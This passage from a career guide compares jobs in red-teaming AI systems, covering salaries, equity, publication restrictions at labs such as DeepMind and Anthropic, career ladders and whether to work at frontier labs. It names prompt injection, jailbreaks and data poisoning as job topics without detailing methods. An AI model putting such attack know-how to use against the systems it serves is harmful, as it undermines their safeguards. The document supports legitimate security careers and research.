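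A good hire can still fail if managers don't want to hear about flaws. A red teamer at an outsourcing firm told Ren and colleagues that the leadership wanted the defenders to win, so it ordered the team to halt its attacks. An employer should decide before hiring who may stop a test and for what reasons. Candidates can ask when somebody last stopped a test and what the team had found.

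## Comparing offers from labs, universities, security firms and governments

A frontier lab can offer a high salary, plenty of computing power and early access to its own models. A government institute may get early access to several labs' models, but it pays much less. Security firms offer a steady supply of different targets, and universities usually let researchers choose their own problems and publish what they find. Employers also differ in job security and in whether the work mainly serves the public or a company.

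### What the advertisements pay

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team (Cyber) role has the widest salary range of the posts compared here, from $320,000 to $850,000. People in this role mostly use AI as a tool. Those who want to attack Anthropic's own products would instead apply for *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), which involves prompt injection, jailbreaks and payment fraud, and pays $320,000 to $405,000.

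Google DeepMind's senior post on the Agentic Red Team, which attacks AI agents, pays a base salary of $174,000 to $253,000, with a 15 percent bonus target and equity. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Security and Privacy, DeepMind* (2026) lists almost the same base salary for building automated attacks on models.

OpenAI pays more for its *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products*, a principal-level job attacking agents such as Codex. Its *Red Team Specialist* mostly measures how much the models could help a hacker and whether their safeguards hold, but also spends some time on prompt injection.

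Two British public bodies pay far less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for researchers to attack the safeguards of frontier models in its *Misuse Red Team*. The job closest to a university post is at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, where an offensive security engineer uses AI to develop new ways of attacking ordinary systems.

Pay figures for security firms are harder to find. In the spring, the jobs site cyberjobs.ai listed two jobs at such firms in *AI Red Teaming & Offensive Security* (2026), one for an AI red teamer at 10a Labs in Washington and one for an offensive security engineer at a start-up called Casco.

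| Post | Advertised in 2026 | Base or stated salary | Bonus and equity | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team (Cyber) | March | $320,000–$850,000 | No amount given | Uses AI in security |
| Anthropic, Safeguards | July | $320,000–$405,000 | No amount given | Attacks AI |
| Google DeepMind, Agentic Red Team | July | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% bonus target, equity | Attacks AI |
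| Google DeepMind, research engineer | May | $174,000–$252,000 | Bonus, equity | Attacks AI |
| OpenAI, Agent Products | August | $347,000–$490,000 | Equity | Attacks AI |
| OpenAI, Red Team Specialist | August | $198,000–$320,000 | Equity | Both |
| UK AISI, Misuse Red Team | September | £65,000–£145,000 | None; large pension contribution | Attacks AI |
| Alan Turing Institute | June | £45,505–£51,465 | None listed | Uses AI in security |
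| 10a Labs, AI red teamer | Spring | $70,000–$90,000 | No amount given | Attacks AI, judging by the title |
| Casco, offensive security engineer | Spring | $200,000 | No amount given | Unclear from the listing |

Someone at the top of DeepMind's Agentic Red Team range would make $290,950 with the full target bonus, which is still less than the bottom of either Anthropic range. Equity could close or widen that gap, but none of these employers discloses how much it grants. The ranges also cover different levels of seniority, so an applicant would need to ask which level an offer is for before expecting anything near $850,000. Applicants may also want to check the employer's own page, because cyberjobs.ai listed the top of the same Anthropic range as $485,000 instead of $850,000.

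Attacking AI doesn't always pay more than ordinary offensive security. On the same jobs site, the trading company Robinhood offered a staff offensive security engineer near Seattle a base salary of $217,000 to $255,000, while DeepMind's senior Agentic Red Team post was then listed at $166,000 to $244,000. The large salaries seem to depend as much on the employer as on the skill.

### Equity, bonuses and allowances

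Equity means shares or rights to shares, and it usually vests, meaning the employee earns it in stages by staying. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of gambling with people's lives, left two months before any of his equity vested and gave all of it up, according to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026). If half of an offer is equity, leaving in the first year can therefore be expensive, which matters to anyone who might want to quit on principle.

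An offer's terms matter as much as its stated value. Google warns that grants of Alphabet shares are discretionary, need the approval of Alphabet's board and create no right to further grants. Alphabet shares are easy to sell once they vest. Shares in a private company may be worth a great deal on paper, but employees can usually sell them only when the company permits it.

A 15 percent bonus target on a $200,000 base salary is $30,000, but the actual payment may be higher or lower. OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026) lists a base salary of $293,000 to $405,000 and says eligible employees can also get performance bonuses and equity. An applicant comparing that with an offer described only as "compensation" should ask for the same breakdown.

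UK AISI, unusually, splits its pay into a base and a "technical allowance". At Level 5, the base is £61,620 and the allowance is £43,380 to £53,380, for a total of £105,000 to £115,000. The allowance is ordinary pay that employees can spend however they like, but AISI's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base. At Level 5 that contribution is about £17,850 a year, whereas the same percentage of £110,000, the middle of the total pay range, would be almost £32,000.

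### Access to models and computing power

A lab's own red team can attack a model before release and persuade the people training it to make changes. AISI's staff also see models early, from more than one company. They share what they find with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but those companies decide what to fix. AISI also promises "ample compute", freedom from product pressure and opportunities to publish.

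University researchers generally have to wait until a model is public to study it, and a lack of computing power can limit which attacks they study. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers free time on 80 A100 graphics processors because many researchers outside industry can't afford to run large models. That is plenty for many projects, since Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues used only 16 processors to test poisoned image data.

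It would be a tight fit for the largest models in the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues, which had 13 billion parameters and trained on about 260 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token, so one model needs

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²² calculations

An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion floating-point operations a second and might average 40 percent of that in practice. All 80 processors would need more than three weeks to train one model, with nobody else using the cluster. The study compared 72 models, though most were smaller. A researcher who wants to do this kind of work should ask a prospective employer how many processors one person can book, and for how long.

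Computing power matters much less to someone who attacks finished products from outside, as Rehberger did. Such a researcher would gain little from a lab's large clusters but might gain a lot from seeing its source code.

### Carlini's move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic

Nicholas Carlini joined Google Brain, a Google research group, in 2018 and called it a dream job. The group later merged into DeepMind. In March 2025 he left for Anthropic and gave his reasons in *Career Update*, on his website (Carlini, 2025). He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had kept publishing only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He blamed DeepMind's leadership but praised his colleagues and direct managers.

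Carlini wants research on flaws in machine learning to be open by default, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems secure. He also thinks scientific papers shouldn't contain promotional language or hedging by lawyers. He gave his colleagues the details of his complaint but didn't publish them, so outsiders can't judge particular decisions.

He spent several months choosing between three options. One was to start a security nonprofit, for which he had several interested funders and a good part of the logistics worked out. He also briefly considered applying for a faculty post. He chose Anthropic because:

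- he could influence the design of large models before release, which he thought would have the most impact in the near term;
- he was better at technical work than at advising other people on theirs, and nonprofits and universities both need skills he felt he lacked;
- he could leave after two months if it went badly, whereas a nonprofit or a university would deserve a commitment of two or three years.

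People comparing offers may overlook the third reason, which is that a job they can easily leave is less risky, even if it looks slightly worse at first. Carlini could count on finding another good job quickly, but a lab job may be harder to leave for someone who needs a work visa or is waiting for equity to vest.

Moving from one large company to another could have led to the same problem, so Carlini spent more than 20 hours talking to people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers. They consistently told him that the company treats safety and security findings as research to publish, but keeps quiet about how it trains its best models. He admits he got some special treatment and doesn't know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. A less famous applicant should treat his account as evidence of what they can ask for, and get their own assurances in writing.

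### Google's side, and what happened next

Less than four weeks after Carlini's post, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper should be published. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the newspaper DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, as well as work in which Google's models did worse.

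This supports Carlini's complaint, but the sources were anonymous and he may have been one of them, so the two accounts may not be independent. According to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that the new process saves wasted effort by telling researchers early what they can publish, and that the lab still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The complaint is about one kind of paper, however, so the total doesn't address it. Still, DeepMind let Carlini and colleagues publish their 2024 attack on OpenAI's models, and its 2026 advertisement for a research engineer lists sharing knowledge through publications as a duty.

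A six-month publication delay is about twice the usual 90-day wait in coordinated disclosure, but would be tolerable for most attack papers. An open-ended veto is much worse, especially for a junior researcher who needs published work to get the next job.

Carlini had planned to stay at Anthropic for a year and then reconsider. He was still there in April 2026, when he appeared on *Feature Interview* (Wilson and Gray, 2026), a podcast about using AI to find and exploit software flaws. His published work at Anthropic includes *The Attacker Moves Second* and the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, so he evidently could continue publishing attacks on AI. But much of his recent work is not about attacking AI. Willison (2026) reported that he had a team of Claude models build a C compiler in February and later appeared in Anthropic's video about Glasswing, its project on finding flaws with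 AI. A researcher who joins a lab to attack models may find other work there more exciting within a year.

### Security firms, start-ups and the companies that buy them

Consultants at a security firm may attack a bank's chatbot one month and a hospital's the next. This is good training in breaking into unfamiliar products but weaker preparation for research, because each test has a deadline and the client usually owns the report. Pay in the table ranges from $70,000 at 10a Labs to $200,000 at Casco, but there are too few jobs and the range is too wide to give a typical figure.

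Larger companies have bought many AI security start-ups. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. Companies use this software to test models from many developers, so Promptfoo may be less independent if one of those developers owns it. An employee who joined a start-up to test many companies' products could end up mainly testing the new owner's.

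A sale may also make employees less money than they expect. Suppose a start-up offers options on 0.2 percent of its shares. Its investors put in $40 million for 30 percent of the company, and if it is sold, they can take either their money back or their share of the price. At a price of $100 million, they take the $40 million, because 30 percent would be only $30 million. The owners of the other 70 percent divide the remaining $60 million, and the employee gets

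$60 million × 0.2 / 70 ≈ $171,000

before tax and before paying the fixed price at which the options let them buy the shares. If the start-up sells for $40 million or less, the employee gets nothing. With half the options vested, the first case pays about $86,000. An applicant should ask what percentage the options represent, how much investors would take first, and what happens to unvested options in a sale.

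An acquired firm may keep its brand for a while. Lakera was still advertising a red-team job under its own name in spring 2026. The main question for job security is whether the new owner wants a team that attacks many clients' systems or mainly wants the product.

### What universities can offer

A professor can spend five years on an attack that no company would pay for, and can publish results that embarrass any company. Where a university offers tenure, a tenured post gives more job security than any other discussed here. Jobs before tenure are much less secure. The Alan Turing Institute's post lasts two years, and many research posts last only as long as a grant.

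Academics can get research funding, though usually less than an AI lab spends. UK AISI says it set up a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 for academics and nonprofits. A grant of that size would pay for roughly one researcher for two years, plus some computing. Companies such as Microsoft also fund university labs.

Some academics combine a university job with work at a company. Zico Kolter, for example, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, a co-founder of Gray Swan and a member of OpenAI's board. Such arrangements can give an academic a second income and access to products and data that colleagues lack, but they can also create conflicts of interest. Anyone offered a joint post should ask who owns the results, whether the company can delay a paper, and whether their university research can still include attacks on the systems of the company and its competitors.

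Public-sector jobs can exclude people for reasons unrelated to skill. Applicants for the Turing job must be eligible for Developed Vetting, a high level of British security clearance that usually requires at least ten years of UK residence. AISI strongly prefers applicants eligible for a lower level, which usually requires two years.

### Whether to work at a frontier lab at all

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to the field's researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argues that safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with a company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He asks lab employees to consider whether they want to be part of that race, but concedes that they have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is a real reason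 to stay.

People who argue for working inside a lab start from that concession. Carlini joined Anthropic to influence models before release. The blogger Scott Alexander argues more broadly, as the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin summarises him in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), that the more careful companies should stay ahead and use their lead to make powerful AI safer before they release it. He adds that if careful people leave, less careful people will do the same work. Buterin replies that in practice this is the same plan as racing for national advantage, because both require the supposed good side to build dangerous AI as fast as it can.

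Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that the burden of proof is on those who stay, because anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason. He also thinks public resignations clearly work. According to Antonin, Coxon's resignation got more than 115 million views and prompted lawmakers to call for regulation. This is good evidence that quitting can attract attention, but it doesn't show that the tenth resignation would have the same effect as the first, or that attention will lead to better rules.

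A middle option is to evaluate AI systems from outside the labs. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes moving to METR, an independent organisation that does this. Benton believes competition makes every lab spend too little on safety, and doubts that governments will restrain the labs while only insiders can see what is happening. Someone who attacks models can do similar work at AISI, with access to unreleased models and no stake in selling them.

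The argument differs a little between attackers and other safety researchers, because an attack gives a company something to act on. Outsiders have made labs change their products, as with the 2024 extraction attack, but vendors were slow to act on some of the flaws that Rehberger and Green reported. Outsiders also arrive too late to affect how a model is trained.

It is unclear whether finding flaws from inside a lab makes it more cautious or just lets it release the next model sooner. Either side could cite DeepMind's advertisement for a research engineer, in which the company says the team's tests feed "the primary leaderboards that model training climbs against". This work directly influences a frontier model, but it also helps build one. An applicant can ask when a red-team finding last delayed a release, for how long, and who decided. If nobody can think of a case, Bengio's criticism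 probably applies.

The people giving advice have interests too. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit building its own kind of safe AI, and his letter is partly an invitation to join such work. Lab employees have salaries and equity that may affect their judgement. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) suspects that such incentives pull too many safety researchers towards cooperating with labs, and reports hearing of people who apply for safety fellowships mainly as a quick way into a lab. This is hearsay, but the salaries in the table make it plausible.

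### Four offers compared

Suppose Mira has just finished a doctorate on data poisoning in London, where she has lived for four years. She has four offers and expects to stay two years in whichever she takes. She wants to publish at least two papers in that time so she can apply for faculty posts afterwards. The figures below are invented but mostly fit the advertisements. They exclude tax and living costs and use an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

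| Offer | Salary over two years | Other money over two years | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab, $340,000 a year | $680,000 | $200,000 in unlisted shares | Managers can block papers |
| Start-up, $200,000 a year | $400,000 | $0 to $86,000 from options, as above | Clients' reports are confidential |
| AISI, £110,000 a year | $286,000 | $46,000 in pension contributions | Labs decide what to fix |
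| University, £48,000 a year | $125,000 | $60,000 from 40 days' consulting | Shared computers |

Mira should first decide whether she is willing to work for a frontier lab. If she finds Bengio's argument convincing, a higher salary shouldn't change her answer. If she is undecided, she can keep the lab on her list and drop the start-up, because she would have little to publish there. A penetration tester who wanted variety and didn't care about papers might well rank the start-up first.

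The university wouldn't block any paper, but waiting for shared computers would leave her time for only two poisoning projects, and both would have to succeed. At the lab or AISI she expects to finish three papers. She asks each of them what happened to the last ten papers that staff submitted for approval. The lab approved six and AISI nine. If those rates hold and each decision is independent, her chance of getting at least two papers out is

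Lab: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ ≈ 65 percent

AISI: 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ ≈ 97 percent

The lab would pay her about $348,000 more over the two years, even if its shares are worthless. She has to decide whether that money is worth an extra one-in-three chance of missing her goal. AISI is the better choice if she is set on a faculty career, but the lab is better if she has debts or a family to support, or would be happy to stay in industry.

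Ten papers are a small sample, and the approval rate leaves out papers that researchers never submitted because refusal seemed certain. She should therefore also ask two or three people who do similar work at each place what they have given up trying to publish.

Before turning the lab down, she can ask it to agree in writing that she may publish any flaw 90 days after reporting it internally, leaving out only customer data and details of anything still unfixed. If the lab agrees, she no longer has the main reason to choose AISI, and the lab offer is clearly better for her.

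## Career ladders and how people move up them

Few employers seem to have written a career ladder for people who attack AI systems. Most of these people climb one written for researchers, software engineers or ordinary red teams, so work that earns a promotion at one company may count for little at another. Titles can also confuse outsiders. At many technology companies, "staff" ranks above senior and "principal" ranks above staff, and people at either rank may manage nobody.

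| Route | Typical titles, lowest first | What mainly earns the next step |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab, research | Research engineer or scientist, senior researcher, research lead | Papers and benchmarks, then leading other researchers |
| Company security team | Red team engineer, senior, staff, principal (or manager, from senior) | Successful attacks and fixes, then tools and influence on other teams |
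| Security firm | Consultant, senior consultant, technical architect, principal researcher | Good client work, then tools and research that others use |
| University | Doctoral student, postdoctoral researcher, assistant professor, full professor | Papers, then grants and students |
| Own company | Co-founder | Customers and investment |
| Independent research | None | Confirmed flaws, talks and paid work |

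### Security teams

GitLab, which makes software for developers, publishes its whole ladder in *Red Team Roles*. A senior engineer needs several years' experience of imitating real attackers. Seniors run the servers behind stealthy attacks, publish blog posts and mentor colleagues. Staff engineers look for tools the team should build and ways to make its work more efficient. A senior engineer can move up to staff and then principal, or switch to management, which leads to senior manager and director.

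These criteria don't include the number of flaws found. GitLab's red team exists mainly to prepare the company for a real attack, and it doesn't do penetration tests. A former penetration tester who joined the team and kept finding flaws without ever helping the defenders improve could wait a long time for promotion.

Google DeepMind has advertised two ranks on its Agentic Red Team. The person in the senior post carries out most of the attacks, writes code that checks later models for the same flaws, and maintains a library of attacks used to help decide when a model is ready for release. The lead does much of this work too, but also directs a group of AI researchers and offensive security engineers as a "technical player-coach" and works with product leaders to influence the conditions for a launch (Google DeepMind, *Security Lead, Agentic Red Team*, 2026).

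Applicants for the senior post must have developed exploits for generative models, but this is only an advantage for the lead post. The lead needs experience managing a small engineering team or leading its technical work, and ideally can explain uncertain risks to executives as well as engineers. A senior engineer who wants the lead job would probably gain more from running a project with two colleagues than from finding another exploit. The lead's base salary starts at $248,000, just below the top of the senior range.

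Staff rank at Anthropic doesn't require managing anyone. For its *Staff Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* role, the company looks for experience in security testing, a record of combining flaws in new ways, and "a public body of work" such as CVE entries, blog posts or disclosed bounty reports. Experience attacking machine learning is only a plus. A web tester with a strong public record may therefore have a better chance of being hired than someone who has attacked a dozen AI products under confidentiality agreements.

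Building tools can also lead to a high rank. Microsoft's *Principal Security Software Engineer* (2025) advertised a job helping to lead the team behind PyRIT, the AI red team's open-source software for attacking generative AI. Applicants needed about six years of programming experience but no experience attacking systems. Microsoft classed the job as an individual contributor role, meaning one that doesn't involve managing people, but preferred applicants with two years of management experience.

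### Labs and universities

Anthropic's research ladder is hard to see from outside. In 2025, Anthropic's *Join the team* explained that researchers and engineers all had the title "Member of Technical Staff". According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half the technical staff had no earlier machine learning experience, and engineers are often first authors on its papers. A penetration tester who wants to do research may therefore not need to change jobs to start. But Built In, a jobs site, notes that Anthropic's public materials don't give detailed promotion criteria. An applicant can ask the hiring manager to describe the last two promotions on the team.

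The next visible step is to lead a team. Anthropic advertised for a *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* to head a new group that will build defences and publish research on how advanced models affect security. Some leadership experience is useful even at senior rank at NVIDIA, which tells applicants for *Senior AI Security Researcher* that they can stand out through papers, patents, talks and red-team tools, or by having mentored researchers and led research programmes.

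In a university, papers help a doctoral student get a first research post and then a faculty job. After that, grants and successful students matter more, so a professor's work becomes more like a manager's.

### Founders and independent researchers

Researchers can skip the career ladder by starting a company. Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder* describes Wil Gibbs, a doctoral student there who turned research that had won a government competition into a security start-up with $1.5 million in funding. The company deals with flaws in ordinary software. A founder who attacks AI systems would also need customers willing to pay for that work, and a good paper doesn't guarantee them.

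Independent researchers have nobody to promote them. Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs gave him a public record that would satisfy most employers, but he was already experienced. For someone starting out, vendor-confirmed reports and repeat clients are better signs of progress than a growing audience.

### Four careers

The four people below were included because they succeeded. Their careers illustrate some of the ways to advance, but we can't tell from them how many people with similar skills stalled or left the field.

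Will Pearce rose mostly by changing employers. In 2019 he was a senior consultant and researcher at Silent Break Security, according to BSidesLV, and taught courses on offensive techniques. Proof Pudding, the copied spam filter, dates from the same year. By 2021 he led the red team for Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy ML group. A later speaker biography says he attacked AI systems there and built tools and methods for assessing them. By 2022 he had joined NVIDIA's AI red team. Swiss Cyber Storm (2022), a security conference, calls him a security researcher there, while SANS says he led the team. He then founded Dreadnode with Nick Landers. Its contest site was running by February 2024, so he went from consultant to founder in about five years.

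*Dreadnode*, an interview on the website of Decibel, one of the company's investors, gives the founders' own account. They admit that Proof Pudding "lacked any of the normal academic rigor", but it was one of the first attacks of its kind on a widely used security product. Pearce also taught at conferences and helped build a contest at DEF CON, which probably helped him because future employers could see his work. None of this proves that the project or the teaching got him a particular job.

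Daniel Fabian rose mostly within Google. According to his profile on The Org, he had led penetration tests at the consultancy SEC Consult and taught a university course on the subject. He started at Google as a security engineer and became technical lead of the team that checks vendors' security. He managed Google's security, privacy and machine-learning red teams until November 2023, and in August 2026 he was signing articles as head of Google's red teams. His degree was in computer and media security, and the profile mentions no training in machine learning. Managers of such teams may not need to be specialists themselves if they can recruit specialists and make good use of them.

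Rich Harang came to the field from data science. By his own account, he finished a doctorate in statistics in 2010, joined the US Army Research Laboratory as a contractor in 2011, and led a team there from 2014. In 2016 he co-wrote a paper on adversarial examples for recurrent neural networks, which read their input in sequence. That November he became the third data scientist at Invincea, a security company that Sophos later bought. The team grew to 18 people, and he led the development of seven models that ran on more than 100 million devices. He moved to Duo Security in 2021 and became a principal security architect at NVIDIA in August 2022.

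Harang mainly produced papers at the Army laboratory and products at Sophos. His results at NVIDIA include training and faster approvals. He led people for eight years, then reached a high rank at NVIDIA in a job for which his résumé lists no direct reports.

Will Schroeder became known for free tools. He was a researcher and penetration tester at Veris Group in 2015 and had already helped create several (44CON, *Will Schroeder*, 2015). InfoconDB's *Will Schroeder / @harmj0y* lists him as a technical architect at SpecterOps, a security firm. In October 2023 he was on the firm's research and development team (BSidesAugusta, *Will Schroeder*, 2023). SpecterOps' *Will Schroeder* now describes him as a principal security researcher who specialises in machine learning and offensive development.

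Schroeder's best-known tool, BloodHound, maps the routes an attacker could take through a Windows network's accounts and permissions. Much of his public work concerns ordinary networks like this, so his career is good evidence that a security firm will reward useful tools, but weaker evidence that it would reward someone who only attacks machine learning models.

### Findings that stay inside the company

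A researcher whose employer bans publishing can spend three years finding serious flaws and leave with nothing to show the next employer. A scientist quoted anonymously in the *Financial Times*, and again in ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, called such a ban "a career killer for a researcher". A ban can also hurt security engineers, since Anthropic's job posting for a staff-level role asks for public work.

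Google DeepMind has been losing more of its researchers since 2023, but it is hard to tell how much its publication rules contributed. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the research company Zeki Data showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder points out that the decline coincided with tighter publication rules. But rivals were also offering large sums in cash and shares, and staff complained about low morale and pressure to build products. The figures cover all kinds of researchers, so the few who attack models may have left at a different rate.

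Early signs of trouble include a year in which a researcher can't add anything to their public CV and an approval request that nobody will give a date for. The researcher can try to publish the method without the finding. For example, someone who has found a prompt injection in an unreleased product could build a small agent on an open model, give it the same weakness and write about that agent. The company would still have to approve the paper, but it would have less to object to.

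General lessons may also be easier to publish. NVIDIA's *Rich Harang* page lists an article of practical advice based on several years of assessments by the company's AI red team. Researchers whose findings must stay secret can keep an internal record of what changed as a result and who can confirm it. This helps with a promotion but much less with an application to another employer. If the company won't approve any publication, the researcher's remaining option is to leave, as Carlini did.

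### A post split between two departments

Research and security departments often have different requirements for the same person. GitLab's *Security Research Engineer Roles* describes a career ladder separate from the one for the company's red team. The research ladder starts at senior rank, and GitLab expects at least five years in security engineering, two of them mainly on research. Staff researchers must be experts in two technical areas and have published research. Staff engineers on the red team need to know GitLab's product well and be able to automate work, but their requirements don't mention published research.

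Suppose Priya works half the week for each team. In a year she publishes a good paper on prompt injection and automates a third of the red team's routine attacks. The research manager sees one paper in one technical area, while the red-team manager sees an engineer who is away half the time. Both might reasonably delay her promotion, even though a full year of either work could have earned it. GitLab's two ladders belong to the same security organisation, but ladders could differ more at a lab where research is a separate department.

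Some jobs combine machine learning and offensive security from the start. GitLab has advertised for a staff security research engineer to study its AI products from within the application security team. An applicant for such a post should ask which manager writes the performance review and which career ladder that manager uses. For someone already in a post split between two managers, it is a bad sign if neither can say what the next promotion requires, or if both praise the work but each expects the other to reward it.

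The best remedy is to choose one ladder in writing and have the other department send the researcher's manager a written assessment each year. The two departments should also agree in advance on what counts toward promotion. For instance, Priya's red-team manager could accept the paper as the outside leadership that GitLab expects of staff engineers. A shared title like Anthropic's would avoid arguments about which job she has, but she would still need to know who decides on her promotion.

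### Reviews that leave no time for research

A researcher who reviews 15 products a year, at three weeks each including the report, spends 45 weeks on reviews. After five weeks of holiday, two weeks remain for research, and one urgent launch can use up both.

Some posts may leave less room than others for publishing and longer projects. DeepMind's Agentic Red Team does rapid assessments for product teams, and the advertisement for its senior post doesn't list publishing as a duty, unlike the one for the company's research engineer post. OpenAI expects its red team specialist for cybersecurity to spend part of their time on reports from its safety bug bounty, which could also leave less time for longer projects.

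Testing tends to start late, which makes it harder to plan around. Among the people Ren and colleagues interviewed in China, 11 described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. The testers often had little standing. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system, and another red team was four part-time interns. Most interviewees were new to the work, so the study shows how people get into this position but not how long they stay in it.

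A researcher has reason to worry when the same flaw appears in three reports in a row, or when a project slips for two consecutive quarters. Automating the repeated tests can help. If automation cut each review from three weeks to two, the researcher in the example would have 17 weeks for research instead of two. But a manager may fill the extra weeks with more reviews, so a good time to agree with the manager on how to use them is before building the tests.

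Under the rules in GitLab's *Security Engineer*, people at staff rank and above can agree with their manager to set aside time to lead one project of their own. The project usually lasts between six weeks and six months and takes one to two days a week. GitLab advises them to quantify the benefit, such as $74,000 saved on bug bounties. Urgent daily work can still come first, and more junior employees, who may need the time most, don't qualify.

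Teaching product teams to do the simpler reviews themselves is slower but may last longer. Harang reports that his training at NVIDIA left four business units able to handle AI security on their own, and that he helped cut the time for some approvals from weeks to days. A researcher whose manager allows neither the training nor the protected days should look for a research post, preferably before their publication gap gets much longer.
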